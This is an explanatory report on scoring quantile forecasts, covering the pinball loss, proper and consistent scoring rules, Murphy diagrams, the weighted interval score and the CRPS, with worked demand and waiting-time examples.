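# Scoring quantile forecasts with the pinball loss, and why a quantile model is not a continuous predictive distribution

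## What a quantile forecast states and what it leaves out

An ordinary forecast gives one value for a future quantity. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) defines a probabilistic forecast as a predictive probability distribution over future quantities or events. Many forecasting models, called quantile models, output only a few quantiles, which are values each paired with the probability that the outcome will fall at or below it. A density model outputs a full distribution, with a density that can be evaluated at any outcome.

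Forecasters usually score quantiles with the pinball loss, which weights errors above and below the stated value differently. They often score densities by the likelihood of the observed outcome. The two methods apply to different descriptions of a probability distribution.

### Three descriptions of one distribution

Suppose the time until the next customer enters a shop averages ten minutes and follows an exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times when customers arrive independently and at a steady rate.

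The distribution function F gives, for every x, the probability that the outcome is at most x. Here F(x) = 1 − exp(−x/10), so the chance that a customer arrives within ten minutes is 1 − exp(−1), about 0.63. As x grows, F rises from 0 towards 1 and never falls.

The density f is the slope of F, so f(x) = exp(−x/10)/10, and the area under f up to x is F(x). At ten minutes the density is about 0.037 per minute, so the probability that the wait falls in the one-minute window centred on ten minutes is about 0.037. A density is a rate, so its value depends on the unit of time. If the shopkeeper measures the same wait in hours, the density at the same moment is about 2.2 per hour, which is greater than 1 and so cannot be a probability.

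The quantile function Q is the inverse of F. It takes a probability p and returns the value that the outcome is at or below with that probability. Setting 1 − exp(−x/10) equal to p and solving for x gives Q(p) = −10 ln(1 − p), so the median wait Q(0.5) is about 6.9 minutes and Q(0.9) is about 23 minutes. The density can also be computed from Q, because f(Q(p)) = 1/Q′(p). At the median, the slope of Q is 20 minutes per unit of probability, so the density there is 1/20, or 0.05 per minute. Computing that slope requires the values of Q near p as well as at p.

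For a smooth distribution like this one, each of the three functions determines the other two. If the distribution function F jumps, it has no exact inverse. By convention, the quantile at level p is the smallest value at which F is at least p, and Koenker (2017) also uses this definition in *Quantile regression 40 years on*. If a product sells nothing in three weeks out of ten, F jumps from 0 to 0.3 at zero, so the quantiles at levels 0.1 and 0.25 are both zero.

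### Five points on a distribution function

Now take a retailer who wants to know next week's demand for a product, and whose model returns five numbers.

| Quantile level | Value (units) | Probability between this value and the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 0.10 (all demand up to 70) |
| 0.25 | 85 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 118 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 140 | 0.15 |

A quantile level is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the outcome should fall at or below the stated value, and the finite list of levels is the quantile grid. Each row of the table gives one point on the distribution function F, from F(70) = 0.1 and F(85) = 0.25 up to F(140) = 0.9. The remaining 0.10 of the probability lies above 140.

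The five quantiles imply a probability of 0.5 that demand falls between 85 and 118, and 0.8 that it falls between 70 and 140. The forecast is also skewed upward, since the 0.9 quantile is 40 units above the median and the 0.1 quantile is only 30 below it.

A quantile forecast doesn't specify how probability is distributed between the quantiles. A quarter of the probability lies between 100 and 118, but it might be spread evenly over that range or sit almost entirely at 101, so many different densities fit the same five quantiles. If the retailer asks how likely demand is to exceed 110, the forecast only narrows the probability to between 0.25 and 0.5.

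The forecast gives even less information below 70 and above 140. The top tenth of the probability could lie at 141 units or at 1,000, so the chance of selling more than 200 could be anything from 0 to 0.1. The forecast doesn't determine average demand either. If demand in those top weeks averages 150, they contribute 15 units to the mean, and if it averages 400, they contribute 40. The retailer knows that demand cannot go below zero, but the five numbers do not contain that fact.

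Koenker presents the same property as a strength. Probability can move on either side of the median without changing the median, as long as none crosses it. A few extreme weeks can therefore shift the mean a lot and leave the quantiles almost unchanged. For the same reason, the quantiles don't show how extreme those weeks were.

### Quantile regression, and why people issue quantiles

*Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) introduced quantile regression, the classical method for producing quantile forecasts. Ordinary least-squares regression estimates the mean of an outcome given explanatory variables such as price and season. Quantile regression instead estimates the quantile at a chosen level, by finding the coefficients that minimise the total pinball loss over the data. At level 0.5 this means minimising the sum of absolute errors, an idea that Koenker traces to Boscovich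 in the 18th century.

Quantile regression gets its name from the share of observations that fall below the fitted line. If the model contains an intercept, about nine tenths of the observations lie below the line fitted at level 0.9. With 200 weekly observations, three coefficients, and no more than three observations exactly on the line, between 177 and 180 must lie strictly below it. Each level has its own coefficients, so a price cut can raise the 0.9 quantile of demand by more than it raises the median. Newer methods often replace the linear formula but keep the pinball loss.

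With a quantile model, nobody has to choose a distribution family in advance. This matters most for models that must handle whatever series a user supplies, from hospital admissions to furnace temperatures, because no single family is likely to suit them all.

Quantiles also take up little space when stored or sent. Five numbers per product per week need a two-hundredth of the space of a thousand simulated outcomes. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams issued their forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths as central intervals at several levels "for practical reasons". A central interval is a pair of quantiles. The 80% interval of the demand forecast, for example, runs from the 10% quantile, 70, to the 90% quantile, 140. Several COVID-19 hubs adopted a common format of 23 quantiles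 for each combination of place, date and horizon, which *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* also uses.

Finally, some decisions need only one quantile. A retailer who accepts running out in one week out of ten stocks 140 units, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Retail forecasting contests have also asked for quantiles. The M5 Uncertainty Competition, which *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) uses as a test case, asked almost 900 teams for nine quantiles of future sales across a large range of products. Many of the best performers predicted the quantiles with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees.

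### Four forms of forecast

*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) classifies the forecasts of time-series foundation models into four forms, one of which is quantiles. Developers train these models on large collections of series and then apply them to new series with little or no refitting.

A point forecast gives a single value for each future period, such as 100 units. It does not include an estimate of uncertainty, although an analyst can add one afterwards from the model's past errors.

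A quantile forecast gives values at a fixed grid of quantile levels, as in the table above. Users can interpolate between the levels fairly safely, but Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that a model trained on levels 0.1 to 0.9 cannot reliably predict the 0.01 or 0.99 quantile without retraining.

A parametric forecast gives the parameters of a chosen family of distributions, such as a normal distribution with mean 102 and standard deviation 27. Those two numbers determine the probability that next week's demand falls in any given range, such as above 200. The choice of family fixes the distribution's general shape, which can be wrong. For example, a normal distribution is symmetric, so its 0.1 quantile cannot be 30 units below the median while its 0.9 quantile is 40 units above it.

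A trajectory ensemble is a set of simulated futures, each covering all the periods ahead. It is the most informative of the four because it shows how the periods move together. Suppose the five quantiles above apply to each of the next two weeks, and the retailer wants to know whether total demand will exceed 280. If demand in the two weeks rises and falls in perfect step, the probability is 0.1. If a high week always pairs with an equally extreme low one, the total can exceed 280 only when the busier week exceeds 210. Both cases fit each week's quantiles exactly. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that even complete distributions for each separate period do not determine the probability of an event that depends on several periods.

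An analyst can therefore compute quantiles, fit a parametric family or take a median from simulated paths without assuming how the periods depend on each other. But going from quantiles to a parametric distribution requires choosing a family, and then generating paths also requires a model of the dependence between periods.

Only 11 of the 53 models that Perez-Diaz and colleagues list produce trajectories, the most informative form of forecast. Another 28 produce only point forecasts, 7 produce quantiles and 7 produce parametric distributions. The four newest, from May to October 2025, are all quantile models. Developers might give up the extra information in trajectories for accuracy and speed. The original Chronos model sampled trajectories, while its successors Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 output quantiles, and their developers report better accuracy and much faster forecasts.

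### Scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. S(P, y) denotes the score of a forecast distribution P when the outcome is y. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, while Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, treat them as penalties. Most recent work uses penalties, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. This report does too, so lower scores are better. For example, the Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

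A useful scoring rule should give forecasters no reason to misreport. Let S(P, Q) be the average score a forecaster expects when she believes the distribution Q and reports P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that she cannot expect a lower, and therefore better, score by reporting anything other than Q. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q.

The Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.25 if she reports 0.9.

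Squared error around the mean of the forecast is proper but not strictly proper. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, shows that the expected penalty is the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between the forecast mean and the true mean. In the shop example, the honest exponential forecast and a forecast that the customer will arrive after exactly ten minutes both have a mean of 10 minutes, so both have an expected penalty of 100.

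Adding the forecast's variance to the squared error makes the rule improper. Statisticians have used this sum, called the predictive model choice criterion, to choose between models. Gneiting and Raftery point out that it rewards a forecaster for hiding her uncertainty. The expected penalty is now 200 for the honest waiting-time forecast and still 100 for the absurd one.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, S(P, y) = −ln f(y). For an exponential forecast with mean m, it equals ln m + y/m. If a customer arrives after ten minutes, a forecast with mean 10 scores 3.30 and one with mean 20 scores 3.50. Changing the unit from minutes to hours subtracts ln 60, about 4.09, from both scores, which makes both negative without changing their order.

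This score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the mean is 10 expects a score of 3.30 from reporting 10, 3.61 from reporting 5 and 3.50 from reporting 20. The logarithm is essential. Gneiting and Raftery show that a rule that uses the density itself as the score is improper and encourages forecasters to concentrate probability where they think the outcome is most likely.

Minimising the average log score over a data set is the same as maximising the likelihood, the most common way to fit a probability model, so many practitioners call the score the negative log-likelihood.

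## Scoring one quantile with the pinball loss

The pinball loss scores a quantile forecast using only the forecast value, its level and the outcome. The loss is the absolute error times the level if the outcome is above the forecast, and the absolute error times one minus the level if it is below. The log score requires a density at the outcome, which a single quantile does not supply.

Write q for the forecast, τ for its level and y for the outcome. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) gives the formula in both of the usual notations:

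L(q, y) = (τ − 1{y < q}) (y − q)

L(q, y) = τ (y − q)₊ + (1 − τ) (q − y)₊

In the first line, 1{y < q} equals 1 if the outcome is below the forecast and 0 otherwise. In the second, the subscript plus sign replaces any negative number with zero, so at most one of the two terms is nonzero. The pinball loss is also called the check loss, tick loss, lin-lin loss or quantile loss.

Suppose next week's demand turns out to be 125 units. The retailer's five quantiles then score as follows.

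| Level | Forecast | Outcome minus forecast | Weight on the error | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 55 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 85 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.75 | 118 | 7 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.9 | 140 | −15 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The 0.9 quantile forecast was 15 units too high, which gives a loss of 1.5. Had demand been 155, the same forecast would have been 15 units too low, and the loss would have been 13.5. At level 0.9, an outcome above the forecast produces nine times the loss of one equally far below it.

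Losses at different quantile levels are not comparable. The losses of 12.5 at the median and 1.5 at level 0.9 do not mean that the retailer's model is better at high quantiles. If demand followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, even a forecast of the true quantiles would have an expected loss of about 0.40σ at the median and 0.18σ at level 0.9.

### Why the true quantile minimises the expected loss

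Suppose a forecaster believes that demand has the distribution function F and is deciding whether to raise her forecast q at level τ by a small amount h.

With probability 1 − F(q), demand is above q. The higher forecast is then closer to the outcome, and her loss falls by τh. With probability F(q), demand is at or below q. The higher forecast is then further away, and her loss rises by (1 − τ)h. (If demand lands between q and q + h, the change is somewhere in between, but the probability of that shrinks to nothing as h does.) The expected change is therefore

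(1 − τ) F(q) h − τ (1 − F(q)) h = (F(q) − τ) h.

So the expected loss has slope F(q) − τ, which is negative when F(q) is below τ and positive when F(q) is above it. Since F never decreases, the expected loss falls and then rises, with its minimum where F(q) = τ, at the τ-quantile.

If the retailer's five quantiles are correct, the expected loss at level 0.9 has a slope of 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15 at a forecast of 118. Each extra unit lowers the expected loss by about 0.15 at first, and the reduction per unit shrinks to zero at 140. For the shop with exponential waiting times, the expected loss is exactly 10 exp(−q/10) + (1 − τ)(q − 10). At level 0.9, this equals 2.35 for a forecast of 20 minutes, 2.30 for the true quantile of 23 minutes and 2.50 for a forecast of 30 minutes.

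The minimiser is not always unique. If F is flat at height τ over some range, the slope of the expected loss is zero there, so every value in the range minimises it. Suppose a wholesaler sells 90 units in nine weeks out of ten, and 290 in the tenth, when one large customer places an order. F equals 0.9 everywhere from 90 up to 290. At level 0.9, forecasts of 90, 200 and 289 all have an expected loss of 18. All of them are 0.9-quantiles, and the convention of taking the smallest gives 90.

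The distribution function of a sample is a step function, so every finite data set has flat stretches. With ten past weeks of sales, any value between the ninth and tenth largest (counting up from the smallest) minimises the total loss at level 0.9, and the software needs a rule for choosing one. At a jump in F, the slope of the loss goes from negative to positive without being zero, so a single value is the quantile for a whole range of levels.

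### The loss as a cost

Suppose the retailer buys the product for €1 and sells it for €10, and leftovers are worthless at the end of the week. Each sale she misses costs her €9 of profit, and each unsold unit costs her €1. If demand is y, ordering q units instead of y costs her 9(y − q)₊ + (q − y)₊ euros, which is ten times the pinball loss at level 0.9. If demand is 125 units and she orders 140, she is €15 worse off, ten times the 1.5 in the table. If she orders 118, she misses seven sales and is €63 worse off.

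Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. If a missing unit costs Cₛ and a surplus unit costs Cₑ, the order with the lowest expected cost is the quantile at level Cₛ/(Cₛ + Cₑ), as *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) sets out. When the two costs are rescaled to add up to 1, a missing unit costs the level and a surplus unit costs one minus the level. Once the retailer has 140 units, one more would sell with probability 0.1 and earn €9, or stay on the shelf with probability 0.9 and cost €1. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 90 cents, so she should stop there. If she paid €5 per unit instead, the two costs would be equal and she should order the median, 100. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) uses this argument to justify training a demand model on a chosen quantile instead of the mean.

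The same arithmetic applies to protection against bad weather, which *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) considers. If each centimetre of flood barrier costs a town €1,000 and each centimetre of water above the barrier does €10,000 of damage, the town should build the barrier to the 0.9-quantile of the water level.

All of this assumes that costs grow in proportion to the error. Costs grow faster for a shop that loses its regular customers after a large shortage. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* replaces the linear costs with powers of the error, and the best order is then generally not the quantile at level Cₛ/(Cₛ + Cₑ). With squared errors, it is an expectile, which depends on how far outcomes lie from the forecast as well as how many lie on each side.

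### Consistency, and scores that lack it

Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, defines the property just derived more generally. A scoring function is consistent for a feature of a distribution, such as its mean or its 0.9-quantile, if the true value of that feature has the lowest expected score whatever the distribution. It is strictly consistent if only true values have that lowest score. The pinball loss is strictly consistent for the τ-quantile among distributions with a finite mean. This holds in the wholesaler example too, because every value on the flat stretch is a true quantile.

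Consistency plays the same role for single-number forecasts that propriety plays for whole distributions. Gneiting shows that applying any consistent scoring function to the corresponding quantile of the forecast distribution gives a proper scoring rule. The rule is not strictly proper, because two distributions with the same 0.9-quantile get the same score however much they differ elsewhere.

Gneiting proves that no scoring function is strictly consistent for a tail average, such as average demand in the busiest tenth of weeks. Banks use this kind of average as a risk measure called conditional value-at-risk. A retailer can therefore rank two forecasters on their 0.9-quantiles, but she has no comparable way to rank them on their forecasts of average demand above that quantile.

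Common error measures are consistent for other features of the distribution, so they give misleading results for quantiles. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150 units. The 0.9-quantile is 150, and three forecasts of it have these expected scores:

| Forecast of the 0.9-quantile | Pinball loss | Squared error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (correct) | 5 | 4,167 | 83% |
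| 100 | 16.7 | 1,667 | 44% |
| 50 | 45 | 4,167 | 39% |

Squared error is lowest for the mean, 100, which demand exceeds a third of the time. Percentage error is lowest for 50, the worst possible answer to the question. Gneiting explains that dividing each error by the outcome gives extra weight to low outcomes, so the forecast that minimises percentage error is the median of a distribution shifted downwards.

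Gneiting's simulation shows that a mismatch between the score and the quantity being forecast can rank uninformed forecasters above an informed one, even for ordinary point forecasts. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset's value. A "statistician" who knew the process forecast the true mean each day, while an "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had the lowest absolute error (0.96, against 0.97 for the statistician) and by far the lowest percentage error. The optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides by the forecast instead of the outcome. The statistician did best only on squared error, the only one of the four measures that is consistent for the mean. A fourth forecaster, who reported the median (0.455 times the mean in this process), had an absolute error of 0.86.

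### Why coverage is not enough

The coverage of a quantile forecast is the share of outcomes that fall at or below it, which should be 90% for the 0.9-quantile. Coverage is a useful diagnostic, discussed in a later section, but it is a bad score because a useless forecast can have the right coverage. Suppose a product always sells something but never a million units. A forecaster who predicts zero in a randomly chosen one of every ten weeks and one million units in the other nine has 90% coverage, but an average pinball loss of about 90,000 units.

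A forecast can have perfect coverage and still be uninformative. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, describe an outcome that is the sum of a signal and some noise, both standard normal. One forecaster sees the signal and states the signal plus 1.28 as her 0.9-quantile. Another ignores the signal and always states 1.81. Outcomes fall below each forecast 90% of the time, but the expected pinball loss is 0.18 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. Jordan (2016), in *Facets of Forecast Evaluation*, calls a forecast ideal if it makes the best use of the information behind it. Both forecasts are ideal by that definition, though the second has no information behind it. Their pinball losses differ because the loss measures both whether a forecast has the right level and how much information it uses.

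### A family of consistent scores

The pinball loss is not the only consistent score for a quantile. Under mild conditions, Gneiting reports, the consistent scores are exactly those of the form

S(q, y) = (1{y ≤ q} − τ) (g(q) − g(y)),

where g is any function that never decreases. If g increases everywhere, the score is strictly consistent. Choosing g(x) = x gives the pinball loss. Choosing g(x) = ln x gives a version for positive quantities in which an error of 10% costs the same at any scale.

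The family works because increasing transformations preserve quantiles. The 0.9-quantile of log demand is the log of the 0.9-quantile of demand, so minimising the pinball loss on either scale gives equivalent forecasts. If g is smooth, the slope of the expected score in the earlier derivation becomes g′(q)(F(q) − τ), which changes sign at the same point.

Other members of the family can be the right choice in practice. In the talk *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors*, Gneiting gives the example of a wind farm that must predict its output. Power grows with the cube of the wind speed up to a saturation point. The operator sells a surplus at a loss and buys a shortfall on the spot market, so the costs are proportional to errors in energy, not wind speed. Scoring a wind-speed quantile by those costs means taking g as the power curve.

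The choice of g can change which model scores best, but only if the forecasts are imperfect. Suppose demand is always 20 units in quiet weeks and 200 in busy weeks, and the two kinds of week are equally common. Two models forecast the 0.9-quantile, and both are always too high.

| Model | Forecast for quiet weeks | Forecast for busy weeks | Average pinball loss | Average with g(x) = ln x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
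| A | 60 | 220 | 3.0 | 0.060 |
| B | 30 | 280 | 4.5 | 0.037 |

Model A has a lower pinball loss because its errors are smaller in units, but model B has a lower loss on the logarithmic version because its errors are smaller in proportion. More data would not change either result, since the figures repeat exactly every fortnight. A shop that throws away unsold units should prefer A.

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that the ranking by pinball loss holds for the whole family if one forecaster has all the information the other has, both use models of the correct form, and neither has to estimate parameters from limited data. If any condition fails, the ranking may depend on g, and real comparisons rarely meet all three.

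Patton also simulated 10,000 days of a series resembling stock returns. One forecaster knew how the mean moved but treated the volatility as constant, and the other knew the volatility but treated the mean as constant. At level 0.05 the second forecaster scored better for every g he tried. At level 0.25 the ranking reversed as the power used for g rose past about one, the power that gives the pinball loss. The pinball loss therefore scored these two quite different forecasts almost equally at that level.

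### Murphy diagrams

Ehm and colleagues prove that every consistent score for a quantile is a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each threshold θ. The elementary score at θ is zero if the forecast and the outcome are on the same side of θ. It is τ if the outcome is above θ and the forecast is not, and 1 − τ if the forecast is above θ and the outcome is not. There are infinitely many consistent scores, but a plot of the elementary scores against θ can cover them all.

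Each elementary score corresponds to a yes-or-no decision. A bet that costs €1 and pays out €10 if demand exceeds θ is worthwhile if the probability of exceeding θ is more than 0.1, which means that the 0.9-quantile is above θ. A bettor who follows a forecast and wrongly stays out misses a gain of €9, and one who wrongly bets loses €1. Dividing these amounts by ten gives the elementary scores at level 0.9. The function g in the general formula sets the weight of each threshold. The pinball loss weights all thresholds equally, and the logarithmic version weights them by 1/θ.

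A Murphy diagram, which Ehm and colleagues named after the meteorologist Allan H. Murphy, plots each forecaster's average elementary score as a curve against the threshold. The area under a curve is the average pinball loss. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good under every consistent score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how the score weights the thresholds.

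For the two demand models, A's curve is 0.05 between 20 and 60 and between 200 and 220, and zero elsewhere. B's curve is 0.05 between 20 and 30 and between 200 and 280, and zero elsewhere. The areas under the curves are 0.05 × 60 = 3 and 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, as in the table. B is better for decisions with thresholds between 30 and 60, and A is better between 220 and 280. With real data the curves are also step functions, so checking them at every forecast and every outcome is enough to show whether one forecaster is at least as good at every threshold.

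Ehm and colleagues applied the Murphy diagram to 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The 0.9-quantile forecasts from a model that allowed for changing weather regimes exceeded the outcome 89.7% of the time, and those from a simple autoregressive model did so 90.9% of the time. Both models had good coverage, but the first gave tighter upper limits, averaging 9.2 metres per second against 9.7 for the second. The first model also did better on the Murphy diagram.

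An analyst can also restrict the area to the thresholds that matter. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) does this for waiting times in studies that stop after a fixed period. The area up to the end of the study gives a usable score, even though nobody observes the longer waits.

Gneiting considers it enough either to tell forecasters the scoring function in advance or to name the quantile and use a score that is consistent for it. Patton argues that naming the quantile is not enough, because forecasters with imperfect models need to know which errors matter most. Patton's advice is better when one organisation uses the forecasts and knows its costs. A weather service has thousands of users with different thresholds, and for such cases Ehm and colleagues recommend the Murphy diagram.

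### Fitting a model and judging it

Forecasters use the pinball loss both to fit models and to evaluate them. They fit a model by minimising its total loss over past data, as in quantile regression. To evaluate the model, they hold it fixed and average its loss over outcomes that were not used in the fitting.

During fitting, the slope of the pinball loss determines how strongly each outcome moves the forecast. *Asymptotic Theory and Phase Transitions for Variable Importance in Quantile Regression Forests* (2025) describes the loss as two straight lines, with a slope that depends only on whether the outcome is above or below the forecast. At level 0.9, each outcome above the forecast pushes it up with weight 0.9, and each outcome below pushes it down with weight 0.1, so the pushes balance when about a tenth of the outcomes are above. An outcome of 1,000 units therefore has the same influence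 on a forecast of 140 as an outcome of 150, an advantage over squared error that *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) points out.

When the pinball loss is used to judge a forecast, the size of the error matters. A forecast of 140 at level 0.9 has a loss of 9 if demand is 150 and 774 if demand is 1,000. One week with demand of 1,000 in a test year adds almost 15 to the average weekly loss, which can be more than the difference between two competing models.

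A low loss on the fitting data is weak evidence of a good forecast. A model flexible enough to reproduce every past outcome exactly has a loss of zero at every level, but its 0.9-quantile will be far too low on many new weeks. Coverage on the fitting data is even weaker evidence, because quantile regression with an intercept gets it about right even when the explanatory variables are useless. Analysts therefore keep some data aside. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* reports results separately for a validation sample and a test sample, at seven levels from 0.05 to 0.95. Analysts usually compare model settings on the validation sample and use the test sample only for the final assessment, because the lowest loss among many settings tends to underestimate the loss on new data.

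A model can be fitted with one member of the family and evaluated with another. If the model has the correct form, any strictly consistent score leads to the same parameters given enough data. Otherwise, the score used for fitting determines where the model fits best. Patton demonstrates this for forecasts of the mean by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, where the line's slope depends on which consistent loss he minimises. The same reasoning applies to quantiles, which is a reason to fit with the score that will be used for evaluation. But Patton adds that this is not always best with limited data, because another loss may give less noisy parameter estimates and so a better forecast, even under the evaluation score.

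## Combining the levels into one score

A forecaster can score a whole quantile forecast with one number by averaging its pinball losses over the levels. When demand was 125 units, the retailer's five quantiles had losses of 5.5, 10, 12.5, 5.25 and 1.5. These add up to 34.75, so the mean pinball loss is 6.95 units.

Averaging the losses keeps the incentive to be honest. The true quantile minimises the expected loss at each level, so reporting all five true quantiles also minimises the expected average. This still holds with unequal weights, as long as none is negative.

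Even with equal weights, levels near the median usually influence the combined score more than the outer levels do, because their expected loss is larger.

### The interval score and the WIS

Central intervals, the format of many COVID-19 forecasts, have their own score. An interval with nominal coverage 1 − α runs from l, the quantile at level α/2, to u, the quantile at level 1 − α/2. The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome y falls outside it:

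IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y)₊ + (2/α)(y − u)₊

The retailer's 80% interval (α = 0.2) runs from 70 to 140. It contains the outcome of 125, so its score is its width, 70. The 50% interval runs from 85 to 118 and misses the outcome by 7 units. Its width is 33 and the penalty is 4 per unit, so it scores 33 + 4 × 7 = 61.

The penalty rate of 2/α makes the correct interval the best one to report. If the retailer lowers the upper end u by one unit, the width falls by one unit and the penalty rises by about 2/α whenever demand is above the interval. These changes balance on average when demand exceeds u with probability α/2, so u should be the quantile at level 1 − α/2. An 80% interval should miss 20% of the time, so α is 0.2 and the rate is 10 per unit.

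The weighted interval score, or WIS, combines K intervals with the median m. Bracher and colleagues define it, with their standard weights, as

WIS = (½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) IS(αₖ)) / (K + ½)

The retailer has two intervals. The median contributes ½ × 25 = 12.5, the 80% interval contributes 0.1 × 70 = 7, and the 50% interval contributes 0.25 × 61 = 15.25. Dividing the total of 34.75 by 2.5 gives 13.9, which is twice the mean pinball loss.

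The pinball losses at the two ends of a prediction interval always add up to α/2 times its interval score. If the outcome is inside the interval, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) at the lower end and (α/2)(u − y) at the upper end, which add up to (α/2)(u − l). If the outcome is above the interval, they are (α/2)(y − l) and (1 − α/2)(y − u), which add up to (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u). The case below the interval mirrors this one. Each weighted interval score in the WIS is therefore the sum of two pinball losses, and the median's term, ½|y − m|, is its own pinball loss. The numerator of the WIS is then the sum of the pinball losses at all 2K + 1 levels, and dividing by K + ½ gives twice their mean.

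An earlier version of the paper by Bracher and colleagues divided by K + 1 and gave the median twice the weight, which would have given the retailer's forecast a score of 15.75. They changed the definition because the old one did not match the pinball loss exactly.

The factor of 2 puts the WIS on the same scale as the absolute error, so if a forecaster gives the same value for every quantile, her WIS is the absolute error of that value. The retailer's median missed by 25 units, but her whole forecast scored 13.9 because its upper quantiles extended as high as the actual demand. The WIS also splits into a term for the width of the intervals and penalties for outcomes above and below them, which helps to diagnose a poor forecast.

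### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is a score for a full distribution. It compares the forecast distribution function F with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

At each x, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most x. In the shop with exponential waiting times, suppose a customer arrives after ten minutes. The integrand is then F(x)² before ten minutes and (1 − F(x))² afterwards. The areas under these two parts are 1.68 and 0.68, so the CRPS is 2.36 minutes.

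The CRPS is also twice the integral of the pinball loss over all levels between 0 and 1:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ L(Q(τ), y) dτ

Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, derived this from a flood-barrier decision like the one in the previous section. If protection costs c per unit of height and each unit of water above it does damage d, then the extra cost of building to the height that is best under the forecast, compared with perfect foresight, is proportional to the pinball loss at level 1 − c/d. They then averaged this extra cost over every ratio c/d between 0 and 1.

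To see why the average is the CRPS, replace τ by F(x) in the integral, which turns it into

2 ∫ (1{x > y} − F(x)) (x − y) f(x) dx

The derivative of the squared gap (1{x > y} − F(x))² is −2(1{x > y} − F(x)) f(x) everywhere except at x = y, where the jump in the squared gap contributes nothing to the integral because the factor (x − y) is zero. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the squared gap to (x − y), whose derivative is 1. If the distribution has a finite mean, the boundary terms vanish, leaving the integral of the squared gap, which is the CRPS.

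We can check this with the shop example, where the true quantile at level τ has an expected pinball loss of −10(1 − τ) ln(1 − τ) minutes. Twice the integral of that loss over all levels is 5 minutes, which is also the expected CRPS of the true distribution.

The identity shows that the CRPS is an average cost for users whose cost ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Laio and Tamea object that the cost ratios of real flood-forecast users are rarely spread this way. Flood damage usually far exceeds the cost of protection, so levels above 0.5 matter most, yet the CRPS gives the same weight to levels below 0.5. Laio and Tamea recommend plotting the cost against the cost ratio instead of averaging it.

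In their case study of a November 2002 flood on the Tanaro river in Italy, two single-value forecasts of the flow one hour ahead had almost the same CRPS, 10.1 and 10.2 cubic metres per second. But the second was better for users with cost ratios below 0.5.

Another remedy is to put a weight function inside the integral. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, propose weighted versions of the CRPS that emphasise the tails or the centre and remain proper.

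### How well a grid approximates the CRPS

The CRPS is twice the integral of the pinball loss over all levels, so twice the mean loss on a grid of levels approximates it. For example, if outcomes are standard normal and the forecast is correct, the expected CRPS is 1/√π, or 0.564. The expected pinball loss at level τ is φ(z), where φ is the standard normal density and z is the τ-quantile. At the nine deciles, these losses are 0.175, 0.280, 0.348, 0.386 and 0.399 up to the median, and they are symmetric about it. Twice the mean of all nine is 0.617, 9% above the exact value.

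| Grid | Number of levels | Twice the mean pinball loss | Difference from 0.564 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 | 5 | 0.554 | −2% |
| 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 | 9 | 0.617 | +9% |
| 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 | 10 | 0.568 | +1% |
| 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, …, 0.95, 0.975, 0.99 | 23 | 0.503 | −11% |
| 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99 | 99 | 0.570 | +1% |

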